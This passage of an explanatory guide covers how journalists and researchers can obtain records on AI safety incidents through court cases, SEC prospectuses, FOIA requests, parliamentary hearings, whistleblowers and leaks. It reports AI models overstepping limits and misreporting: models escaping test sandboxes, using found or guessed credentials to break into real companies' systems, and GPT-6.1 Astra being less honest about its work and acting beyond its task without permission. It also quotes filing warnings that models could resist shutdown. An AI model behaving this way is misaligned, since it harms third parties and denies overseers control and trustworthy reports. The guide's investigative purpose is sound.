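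The lawyers on each side chose exhibits to win an argument about a charity, so evidence on safety was relevant only where it helped show whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The judge also limited what they could say about AI's dangers in general. The case ended on May 18, when the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, an investors' guide. The verdict therefore didn't establish whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, but the emails and transcripts remain public.

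### Training records in the case against Meta

A judge can open records that a company wants to hide. The novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta for copyright infringement in 2023 for training its Llama models on their books. Meta asked the court to let it black out parts of its employees' messages. In January 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing that the request's purpose was "to avoid negative publicity".

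The messages showed that Meta employees had downloaded books from LibGen, an online library of pirated copies. One engineer wrote that downloading pirated files on a company laptop didn't feel right. According to an internal memo, the team got approval to use LibGen for Llama 3 after taking the question to "MZ", presumably Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. The memo also included a warning that press coverage could weaken Meta's position with regulators.

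Like the Rosen memo in the reactor hearings, these papers recorded insiders' doubts at the time, but they didn't win the case. In June 2025 Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on the authors' books was fair use, mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence that it hurt the market for their work. The record also contains little about dangerous capabilities, since the authors had no reason to ask for tests of them.

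Lawsuits over deaths could reach safety records more directly, because the families have to show what a company knew about the danger. In one such case, families from Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town where a mass shooting took place in February 2026, accuse OpenAI of ignoring safety warnings (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). A coalition of advocacy groups is also suing Anthropic and other developers, and claims that the developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

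A complaint contains only one side's allegations, and the plaintiffs may have written it without seeing any internal documents. A judge can dismiss the case before discovery begins. The company can also settle, which can compensate the plaintiffs without making any exhibits public. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families whose children had used Character.AI's chatbots.

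### From a confidential draft to a public prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business to investors. Since 2012, companies have been able to first submit a confidential draft, so they don't have to reveal sensitive information for an offering they might abandon, as National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026) explains. SEC staff comment on the draft, and the company revises it.

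The confidentiality ends if the offering goes ahead. The company must publicly file the registration statement and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it starts the road show, a series of presentations to investors. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes this rule, which lets outsiders compare what the company first submitted to the SEC with the final public version.

By December 2026, Anthropic had a public registration statement but OpenAI didn't. OpenAI sent the SEC a confidential draft in May, according to SmartAsset, and announced it on June 8. Bonifacic quotes the company's explanation, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." Altman said in September that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026, so the draft may stay confidential for a long time, or permanently if the company abandons its plan to go public.

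Anthropic (2026) announced its own confidential draft on June 1. It released the public version on October 26, a few weeks after Reuters reported on a copy of the draft. The later dates come mostly from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

| Document or event | Date for Anthropic | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| First draft to the SEC | By June 1, 2026 | Only once the public filing is due |
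| Public Form S-1 | October 26, 2026 | Yes |
| Amended Form S-1 | November 2, 2026 | Yes |
| Price range | November 10, 2026 | Yes |
| First day of trading | November 19, 2026 | Yes |
| SEC's comments and Anthropic's replies | Around mid-December at the earliest | After the SEC releases them |

Anthropic's offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). xAI's parent company, SpaceX, went public in June, so its registration statement is also available. Anyone can read all of these documents on EDGAR, the SEC's free database, without making a request.

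### What Anthropic told investors about safety incidents

Anthropic's S-1 is 335 pages long, and 93 of those pages are risk factors, which describe what could hurt the investment. SpaceX used 38 pages for its risk factors, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News.

Most of the section is about what might happen. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns that models could "resist shutdown" and that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’* quotes an admission that much of the company's evidence about how fast AI is speeding up its research comes from "lagging indicators". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* cites another admission, that someone could inadvertently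 disable Anthropic's safeguards. These statements don't show that any of the risks has materialised.

The filing also describes events that did happen:

- Four models got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic blames an error in cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, which left the environment connected to the internet.
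- One of them, an early version of a model, had a task it couldn't complete. It found a stored password, took administrator control of another organization's system, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's data.
- Anthropic delayed the start of training on a new base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft of model weights.
- It suspended some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, in which models learn by trial and error.
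- In September 2025 it caught hackers backed by the Chinese state using its coding tool against about 30 targets, a few of them successfully.

NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated report, calls the escapes "previously undisclosed". This is doubtful, because Anthropic had announced three similar breaches in July and another in September. Some details may be new, such as the length of the sessions. An investigator should compare the filing with the earlier announcements and note any facts that appear in only one.

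The prospectus doesn't name the organizations whose systems the models entered, and it gives only Anthropic's interpretation of what happened. The company says it found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with one another. Readers can't check this because the prospectus doesn't include the logs.

The blogger thezvi read the whole filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and thought it played down both the danger and what Anthropic would give up for safety. He also complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly. His criticism of the emphasis seems fair, though it is hard to argue that Anthropic hid the subject in a filing with 93 pages of warnings. But the length isn't strong evidence of candor, because companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News.

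### Why a prospectus is more reliable than a blog post

Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves, because a company that has warned investors about a problem is harder to sue when it happens. *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*, a Reuters report published by CNA, makes this point about SpaceX's draft filing, which mentioned official investigations into sexual images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. This protection gives companies little reason to keep their lists of risks short, and a long list may hide the important ones.

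Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if the registration statement contains a materially false claim or an omission that makes it misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they investigated the claims with reasonable care, so several groups of lawyers have a reason to check the text.

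Courts have also made it risky for companies to describe a past event as only a possibility. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the federal appeals court for California and other western states let investors sue Google's parent company for warning that privacy problems might occur when, according to the investors, its executives already knew about one. This may explain why a prospectus sometimes says plainly that an incident happened, amid pages of "could" and "may".

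But the law protects investors, so the organization whose system a Claude model entered can't sue under Section 11 unless it also bought shares. Anthropic has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. A test result that would alarm a safety researcher might make no noticeable difference to a company that had $33 billion in revenue in nine months.

SEC staff review a prospectus for missing or unclear information. They don't check whether the company's models are safe, and they normally have no model to test. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

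### Redactions and the SEC's letters

Companies attach their major contracts to a registration statement. They can redact terms without asking the SEC first if the terms are unimportant to investors and normally kept private, but SEC staff can demand the full text. An investigator might check Anthropic's cloud-computing contracts for clauses on security or on who pays for an incident, and note which parts are redacted.

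A company can also ask the SEC, under Rule 83, to keep parts of its letters confidential. The SEC doesn't decide whether the claim is valid until somebody requests the material under FOIA, and the company then has to justify the secrecy. Text omitted from a published letter is therefore worth requesting, since the SEC may never have examined the company's reasons.

The SEC releases its comments on a share offering, and the company's replies, no earlier than 20 business days after clearing the offering. SpaceX's letters appeared on July 13, 31 days after its shares began trading, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's Review of SpaceX*. The SEC's first letter had 56 comments, compared with an average of 22 in a survey by the accounting firm Deloitte.

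The letters showed things that comparing the drafts couldn't. For example, the SEC had questioned whether SpaceX should report its AI business as a single unit, but the company defended its choice and the prospectus barely changed. If the SEC asked Anthropic to say more about its escaped models, their letters should include the question and the answer. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, noticed that the November amendment contained new text on AI safety. Until those letters come out, outsiders can't tell whether the SEC asked for the text or Anthropic added it on its own.

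As a listed company, Anthropic must now also file annual and quarterly reports, and report any material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. The incident rule concerns harm to the company's own systems and information, so it may not cover a model that breaks into someone else's computer, the kind of incident the S-1 describes. Employees who think a filing is false can complain to the SEC, but the SEC keeps those complaints confidential.

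### What legislators can demand and what they publish

A committee of the US Congress can subpoena documents or testimony, and a company that refuses risks a lawsuit or prosecution for contempt. A company can't count on trade secrecy as grounds for refusing, because the committee can overrule that objection. But most inquiries begin with a letter asking for voluntary answers, as the Senate's probe of the Hugging Face break-in did. Senators often publish the letter but don't always publish the reply.

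FOIA doesn't cover Congress, so the committee running an inquiry decides which of its records the public sees. Unpublished committee records normally stay closed for 20 years in the Senate and 30 in the House, or longer if they contain sensitive personal information.

A committee can leave most of the records it collects out of its published report, as the investigation of Boeing's 737 MAX shows. After two crashes killed 346 people, a House committee collected roughly 600,000 pages from Boeing, the aviation regulator and others. Its damning 2020 report was about 240 pages long and quoted Boeing employees who had warned about safety before the crashes. The quotations were real, but readers had to trust that the committee's staff had chosen them fairly.

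Politicians' own aims can also affect what a hearing puts on record. A chairman who wants new legislation may look for evidence of recklessness, and one who opposes it may call witnesses who say the industry is managing well. A full transcript is therefore more useful than the committee's summary or a selected clip.

### The Australian inquiry into a Medicare portal

An Australian inquiry concerns OpenAI's access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. OpenAI accessed the portal on June 18, 2026. The government learned about it on September 10, and the inquiry held a hearing on October 6.

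These three dates show that the government didn't know for 84 days. They don't show when OpenAI found out, which is the first thing to look for in the transcript. If the company found out in June, it kept quiet for nearly three months. If it found the access in its logs in early September, it reported quickly but had been monitoring its systems poorly.

Australian parliamentary committees have broad powers to summon people and demand documents. The Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 allows up to six months in prison for a person who commits contempt, and a fine of up to A$25,000 for a company. A fine of that size wouldn't deter OpenAI, and Australia would have trouble enforcing a summons against executives in California. Committees usually invite witnesses instead and rely on the embarrassment a refusal would cause.

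A hearing can leave several kinds of record:

- the transcript, which Parliament publishes in its official record, Hansard
- written submissions that the committee has accepted and decided to publish
- papers that witnesses hand over at the hearing
- answers to "questions on notice", which witnesses take away and answer in writing

The written answers are easy to overlook because they can arrive weeks after reporters have left, but agencies often use them to supply a number or date that they first had to check in their files. A committee can also take evidence in private and keep documents closed. In an AI inquiry, it might do so to protect patients' information or the details of a security weakness.

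Journalists can quote the published transcript, but the 1987 act stops Australian courts from using parliamentary evidence to attack a witness's truthfulness. Anyone suing OpenAI over the Medicare access would need to prove the same facts with other documents.

The hearing helps with a records request because it shows that certain papers probably exist. Australia's Freedom of Information Act 1982 covers Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, and normally gives it 30 days to answer. A researcher could ask for the message in which the government learned of the access on September 10, and for any assessment of which records were exposed. The agency might refuse parts on grounds of national security, law enforcement or business confidentiality, but it would find it much harder to claim that nothing had happened.

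### The Federal Trade Commission's closed file

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, may be assembling the most complete US government file on frontier developers. An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026, that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. In October it sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the demand covered consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security.

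Outsiders know these subjects because Anthropic had to warn its investors. OpenAI has no public registration statement, so outsiders have no equivalent description of any demand it has received.

The file is closed to the public for two reasons. Section 21 of the FTC Act exempts material that a company supplies in an investigation from FOIA, whether the company provided it in response to a demand or volunteered it to avoid one. The FTC's own memos and interview notes fall under FOIA's Exemption 7(A), which covers law-enforcement records if their release could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement. Investigators would lose some of their advantage if a company could read their questions to its competitors or learn what a former employee had told them.

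Exemption 7(A) ends when the FTC closes its investigation, so a researcher could then ask for the closing memo and perhaps get part of it. Section 21 would still exempt the company's documents, and the company can ask for them back if the FTC hasn't used them in a proceeding. The statute doesn't allow the FTC to withhold the documents from a congressional committee, but the FTC must tell the company about the committee's request.

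Even a complete copy would cover only what the FTC's lawyers chose to ask about, and they are mainly looking for unfair practices and broken promises to consumers. They might ask for the tests behind a claim that a product is secure but never ask about a product that a company kept for its own use.

A few documents can become public during an FTC investigation. If a company formally asks the FTC to cancel or narrow a demand, its petition and the agency's decision normally go on the public record, apart from confidential passages. A petition often includes the demand itself, so the FTC's website is worth checking regularly for new petitions. In July 2023 the *Washington Post* obtained and published a 20-page demand that the FTC had sent OpenAI in an earlier investigation. It contained none of OpenAI's answers, but the questions showed which records the FTC expected an AI company to have. A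 lawsuit would make more documents public, because the FTC would have to show a judge some of its evidence, and the company would have to argue for each document it wanted sealed.

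## What whistleblowers and leaks have supplied

Courts and legislators can make a frontier developer hand over documents, but they first need a reason to think the documents exist. Employees may already have read them. An employee who is worried about a model's safety can disclose information in three ways:

- A protected report goes to an authority named in a whistleblower law, such as California's attorney general. The law shields the employee from retaliation, but the public usually never sees the report.
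- A public statement comes from an insider who gives a name and can answer questions. It may include no documents at all.
- A leak is an unauthorized document or account that someone gives to the press. It can contain the best evidence of the three, but the source has the least protection, and readers often can't tell who the source is.

### Protected reports in California

SB 53 gives its strongest protections to a "covered employee", which the California Legislature defined as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The exact number of people this includes is unknown. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that a court could read the phrase broadly enough to cover anyone who works on information security. A narrow reading would cover only the few members of a safety team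 who deal with catastrophic risk.

A covered employee may report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The employee needs "reasonable cause" to believe this, not proof. The report can go to the attorney general (who runs a hotline), a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The act doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress.

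Other employees have narrower protection. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government, including, now, violations of SB 53. For example, it would protect an engineer outside the safety team who reported that the company had misled the public about its framework, but not one who reported a catastrophic danger that broke no rule.

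Contractors have neither protection. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53 before it passed, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. This is a serious gap, because developers often hire contractors to attack and test their models. LawAI also criticizes SB 53's high threshold for danger. A risk to 50 people's lives falls just short of the law's definition of catastrophic risk, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person.

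An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether its conduct would frighten other employees. The state's own fine is at most $10,000 per violation, so the lawsuit is a greater threat to a large developer.

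Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The employee gets a monthly update, and the company's officers and directors must see the reports and responses every quarter, unless a report accuses one of them. These records could matter in a later lawsuit because, like the Rosen memo in the reactor hearings, they would show when the people in charge learned of a warning. But employees may hesitate to use the channel, since the company could probably work out who wrote many of the reports.

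A protected report can easily remain hidden from the public. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, as it does companies' incident reports. That clause doesn't mention other employees' reports, but California's Public Records Act separately exempts complaints to the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who goes to the press after getting no response from the state, even in an emergency.

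From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized totals and other general information about covered employees' reports. An investigator should request both this report and Cal OES's report on incidents. If the attorney general received several warnings from employees in a year when companies reported no incidents, the companies might be interpreting their reporting duty too narrowly.

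### The EU's rules and the bill in Congress

The European Commission launched a whistleblower tool for the AI Act in late 2025. It is meant for people who work with AI providers, while anyone can use a separate complaint tool, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous, receive updates and answer officials' questions through an encrypted system, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The AI Office should tell them what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

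At first, the European Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool offered little more than confidentiality. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* notes that the EU's Whistleblower Directive didn't automatically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act until August 2, 2026. EU countries' laws should now protect them from retaliation.

The directive is broader than SB 53. It covers contractors, former employees, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer for the whistleblower's actions. It also protects employees who go public if an authority hasn't acted in time or if there is reason to believe the public is in imminent danger.

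However, the directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, so a danger that breaks no EU rule may fall outside it. It also works through national laws and courts, which may be little help to someone fired in San Francisco. The public is unlikely to get a copy of the report, because the Commission can refuse to release it, citing its investigation and the whistleblower's privacy.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report a security weakness, a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. As introduced, it would protect reports to regulators, Congress and managers, but not to journalists.

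Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If both houses don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire, and supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress controlled by Democrats.

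### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's treatment of departing employees did much to prompt this legislation. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that employees leaving the company could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize it. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, which helps explain why outsiders hadn't heard of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

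Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and said he hadn't known about the threat to former employees' shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to cancel the shares. His signature made his explanation much harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause. OpenAI told former employees that they could keep their shares, and released most of them from the promise.

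In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws wouldn't help them, because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they worried about weren't illegal yet. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to stop employees from criticizing the company over risks
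- to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to punish employees who go public after other channels have failed

In July, news broke that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, they objected that the company's agreements seemed to require employees to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. Federal rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations to the SEC. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop anyone. The SEC normally keeps such complaints secret, but the *Washington Post* got the whistleblowers' letter from Senator Grassley's office. The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any action against OpenAI in response to the complaint.

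OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer found it vague about specific protections and noted that reports go through OpenAI's legal department, which would also have to defend the company. In December 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish a policy too.

The letter also influenced legislators. The California Assembly's privacy committee quoted it in an analysis of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed. SB 53 then gave covered employees some of what the signatories had wanted, including an anonymous channel and the right to report a serious danger that wasn't illegal. It left out their fourth request, protection for employees who go public as a last resort.

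### What named insiders can tell the public

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the system card for GPT-6 Astra. He resigned in late September 2026 and, in an article for *The Atlantic*, blamed the company's "unimpeded optimism" for making things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). The blogger thezvi points out in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson isn't especially worried about human extinction but thinks OpenAI is too careless about more ordinary dangers.

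Robinson is a strong witness to how OpenAI prepares its system cards. An investigator could ask him who decided what went into the Astra card, whether the company removed any findings, and which teams objected. He may not be free to answer, but the questions would also be useful in a subpoena.

Other insiders have mainly offered their opinions of the risk. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Some of these insiders have given up well-paid jobs to speak. Their statements show what people close to the work believe, but not what a particular test found.

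Speaking up can be risky even at a company that seems to tolerate it. On September 11, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI fired him and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, within about three weeks.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the testing nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Associated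 Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the three fired researchers wrote in an open letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In its full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI didn't describe the breach, so outsiders can't judge which side is right.

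The dispute shows how limited SB 53's protection is. METR isn't on the act's list of recipients, so the act probably wouldn't protect a conversation with METR even if it concerned a catastrophic risk. Korbak's warnings to his managers might be protected if he had reasonable cause to believe they revealed a specific and substantial danger. If he sued and showed that the warnings contributed to his firing, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway, and its investigation file could become evidence.

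Congress could also ask for that file. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said he would send OpenAI a "demand for transparency", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, as Lau and colleagues report, so a committee could follow up with a subpoena.

### Five disclosures through the press

The table covers some important cases from 2025 and 2026. They range from an unreleased government report to a company executive's on-the-record statements, so not all of them are strictly leaks.

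| What the press revealed | How others confirmed it | How long it stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during tests | Google confirmed it | About four months after the first break-ins, and seven weeks after Google learned of them |
| GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on safety tests | OpenAI's head of safety systems described the results | Unclear, because the dates of the tests aren't public |
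| The White House had drafted a framework for reviewing models before release | An unnamed official, and later the government's own list of records | The text is still unpublished, more than four months after its date |
| The government had an unpublished report on a red-teaming exercise | Participants spoke to WIRED | About ten months after the exercise |
| Anthropic was circulating a draft federal AI law | Anthropic defended the draft | Unclear |

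The Gemini break-ins happened in May 2026, during cybersecurity tests run by an outside firm, Irregular. One test asked the model to get information from an invented company with the same name as a real one. Somebody had left the test environment connected to the internet, and Gemini guessed passwords until it entered the real company's system. In two other tests, it found login details in public code repositories and used them to enter other companies' systems. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, blamed a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner.

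Irregular told Google about the Gemini break-ins in late July, after the Hugging Face break-in had become public. Google informed the three companies and federal authorities but not the public, explaining that the model had done no damage. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites researchers to find security flaws for pay. This isn't a good comparison, because the three companies hadn't invited Gemini. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google confirmed the break-ins only after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*.

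Google still hasn't named the three companies or the version of Gemini. It also says the model stopped when it identified the systems as real, but outsiders can't check that claim without the logs. If federal authorities received a written notice, a FOIA request for it could be worth trying. The requester would first have to find out which agency Google told, and might send the request to both the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency.

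The *Journal* revealed the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28. OpenAI had been planning to release the model in October, but Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it "didn't quite meet" the company's standards. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less honest about what it had done and sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission. It had also become better at finishing long tasks, and Jain said it was hard to encourage this without making the model overstep its limits.

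Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the report didn't name the two safety tests on which the model did worse. Since OpenAI never released the model, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report under SB 53, and the full results may stay inside the company.

The press began reporting on the White House framework before it was finished. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported on July 1 that officials were in advanced talks with AI companies about voluntary standards, and The Information reported on July 27 that the companies had received a draft. Outsiders learned from these reports that there was a document to request, and Protect Democracy requested it 11 days after the second report. However, a newspaper's summary can't show exactly what the companies agreed to.

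WIRED's report was about an earlier government exercise. In October 2024, at a computer security conference in Virginia, several dozen researchers spent two days red-teaming AI systems, or deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They found 139 new ways to do so, as well as weaknesses in the government's own guidance on testing. NIST completed a report but didn't publish it. In August 2025, unnamed sources told WIRED that officials had held back this and other AI documents because they feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

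That explanation depends on anonymous sources, but the exercise had many witnesses. An investigator can contact participants and ask NIST for the report on the "October 2024 red-teaming exercise at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security". NIST would have a weaker case for withholding this report than for withholding a developer's confidential test results, especially if the report is final.

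Anthropic's leaked draft bill shows the advantage of having the full text. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin examined the bill's rules for halting dangerous AI training. He noticed that one clause seemed meant to take away states' power to stop a model, but that the drafters hadn't connected it to the part of the bill that overrides state law. A source's summary would probably have left this out. After the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite some of the bill's limits on the states.

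### How to test a leak

An investigator should first find out where the information came from. For a document, this means asking who wrote it and when, how the source got it, and whether any pages are missing. For a news story, it means finding the first report. Many outlets covered GPT-6.1 Astra's tests, but Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* and the other articles discussed here all relied on the *Journal*, so they count as one source.

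Retellings also introduce errors. The Hindustan Times headline *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* refers to "AI companies", but the article gives no evidence that the three companies were in the AI business. The Standard reported that GPT-6.1 Astra "frequently ignored instructions", which is broader than Jain's remarks about permission and honesty. An investigator who quoted either phrase could give the company an easy way to dismiss an otherwise accurate story.

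The next step is to find someone who can confirm the information independently. Two employees who read the same internal memo can confirm that it exists, but not that its conclusions are correct. People with separate records, such as the testing firm or the organization whose system a model entered, are better sources. It also helps to ask the company specific questions, since "Did a version of Gemini enter a real company's network in May?" is harder to avoid than "Is Gemini safe?"

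Companies' responses to leaks vary in reliability. Google had reason to deny the break-ins, so its confirmation is good evidence that they happened. Its claim that they caused no damage is less reliable because it helps the company. OpenAI's denial that it fired the three researchers for raising concerns can't be checked until the company explains what they did.

Investigators can also compare a leak with published documents. If somebody leaks a model's safety scores, an investigator can check whether the test names and the scores for older models match the developer's system cards. Companies change their tests, so differences don't prove a forgery, but the source should be able to explain them. Sometimes an official document comes out later and can be checked directly against the leak, as Anthropic's public prospectus could after Reuters reported on the draft.

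Forgery is a growing danger because AI tools can produce convincing memos and chat logs. An original file is better evidence than a screenshot, though a good forger can fake both. Small details, such as who reported to whom on a given date, are often harder to invent, and a former employee can check them without seeing the whole document.

An investigator should ask what the source wants. An employee may be worried about safety, angry about a dismissal, or hoping to help a competitor. Executives have motives too. Jain's account made OpenAI look responsible while the company was calling for slower development, and it came out a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. A motive doesn't make a claim false, but it suggests what the source may have left out. A source who risks money or a career is more likely to be sincere, but can still be wrong about the facts.

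The reactor critics of 1972 had an advantage that AI investigators usually lack, because they could question the authors of leaked memos under oath.

### What leaks leave out

Leaks rarely contain a complete set of data. A source usually takes whatever seems most important and is easiest to copy. Erick Turner's study of antidepressants depended on the FDA's complete list of trials. If an employee had leaked one failed trial, doctors still wouldn't have known how many others were missing from the journals. Similarly, one alarming transcript from a safety test can prove that a model did something, but not how often.

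Leaks are also hard to use for comparing companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents involving Irregular before Google confirmed its own, according to Hindustan Times. Each company chose what to say and when, so readers can't tell whose model was most likely to escape or whose test environment was least secure. More leaks seem to come from OpenAI than from its competitors, but this may only be because it has more unhappy employees or gets more attention from reporters.

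Routine failures are the least likely to leak, because few people would risk their jobs to disclose that a monitoring tool missed a minor problem, even if it missed one every week. Records of these failures can still reveal a serious weakness.

Investigators shouldn't infer much from an absence of leaks. If nobody has leaked a warning about a model, its developer may have had no warnings, or people who knew of warnings may have decided that disclosing them wasn't worth the risk.

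### Legal risks for sources and recipients

The most immediate risk for a source is losing their job. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, after an investigation into alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he had only shared a planning document with three outside researchers for feedback, after checking it for sensitive information. Wiblin writes that the *Wall Street Journal* also linked the 2026 firings to a leak investigation. Employees may therefore risk their jobs even if they have never spoken to a reporter.

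A company can also sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement or theft of trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The immunity doesn't cover giving the same document to a journalist, or reporting a danger that breaks no law. Criminal charges over trade secrets require proof that the person meant to benefit someone economically, so prosecutors might find it hard to convict an employee who leaked safety results out of concern for the public.

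Leaking government secrets carries greater risks. The Trump administration now claims that the White House framework contains classified information, so an official who gave a reporter a copy could face prosecution under the Espionage Act. That law makes no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

Recipients have more protection in the United States. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that a radio host wasn't liable for broadcasting an illegally recorded phone call, because the call concerned a public issue and he had played no part in recording it. A journalist who helps a source break into a computer, or pays for stolen files, can't rely on that ruling. Recipients who trade shares in Anthropic or another listed company because of an unpublished safety problem could also be committing insider trading.

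Journalists may also have to fight in court to keep their sources' identities secret. California's shield law protects reporters from contempt charges for refusing to name a source. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), an appeals court applied it to websites that had published Apple's plans for a new product. An academic or activist who isn't working on a publication may not qualify. There is no federal shield law.

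Investigators can reduce the risk to a source by never making contact through a work account or device, and by checking original files, before publishing them, for hidden marks or unusual wording that could identify who copied them. Ideally, an employee should see a lawyer before copying anything. Their conversation about which law applies is usually privileged, and the lawyer may find that reporting to the attorney general or the SEC would be safer than leaking.

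## One incident traced through its documents: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

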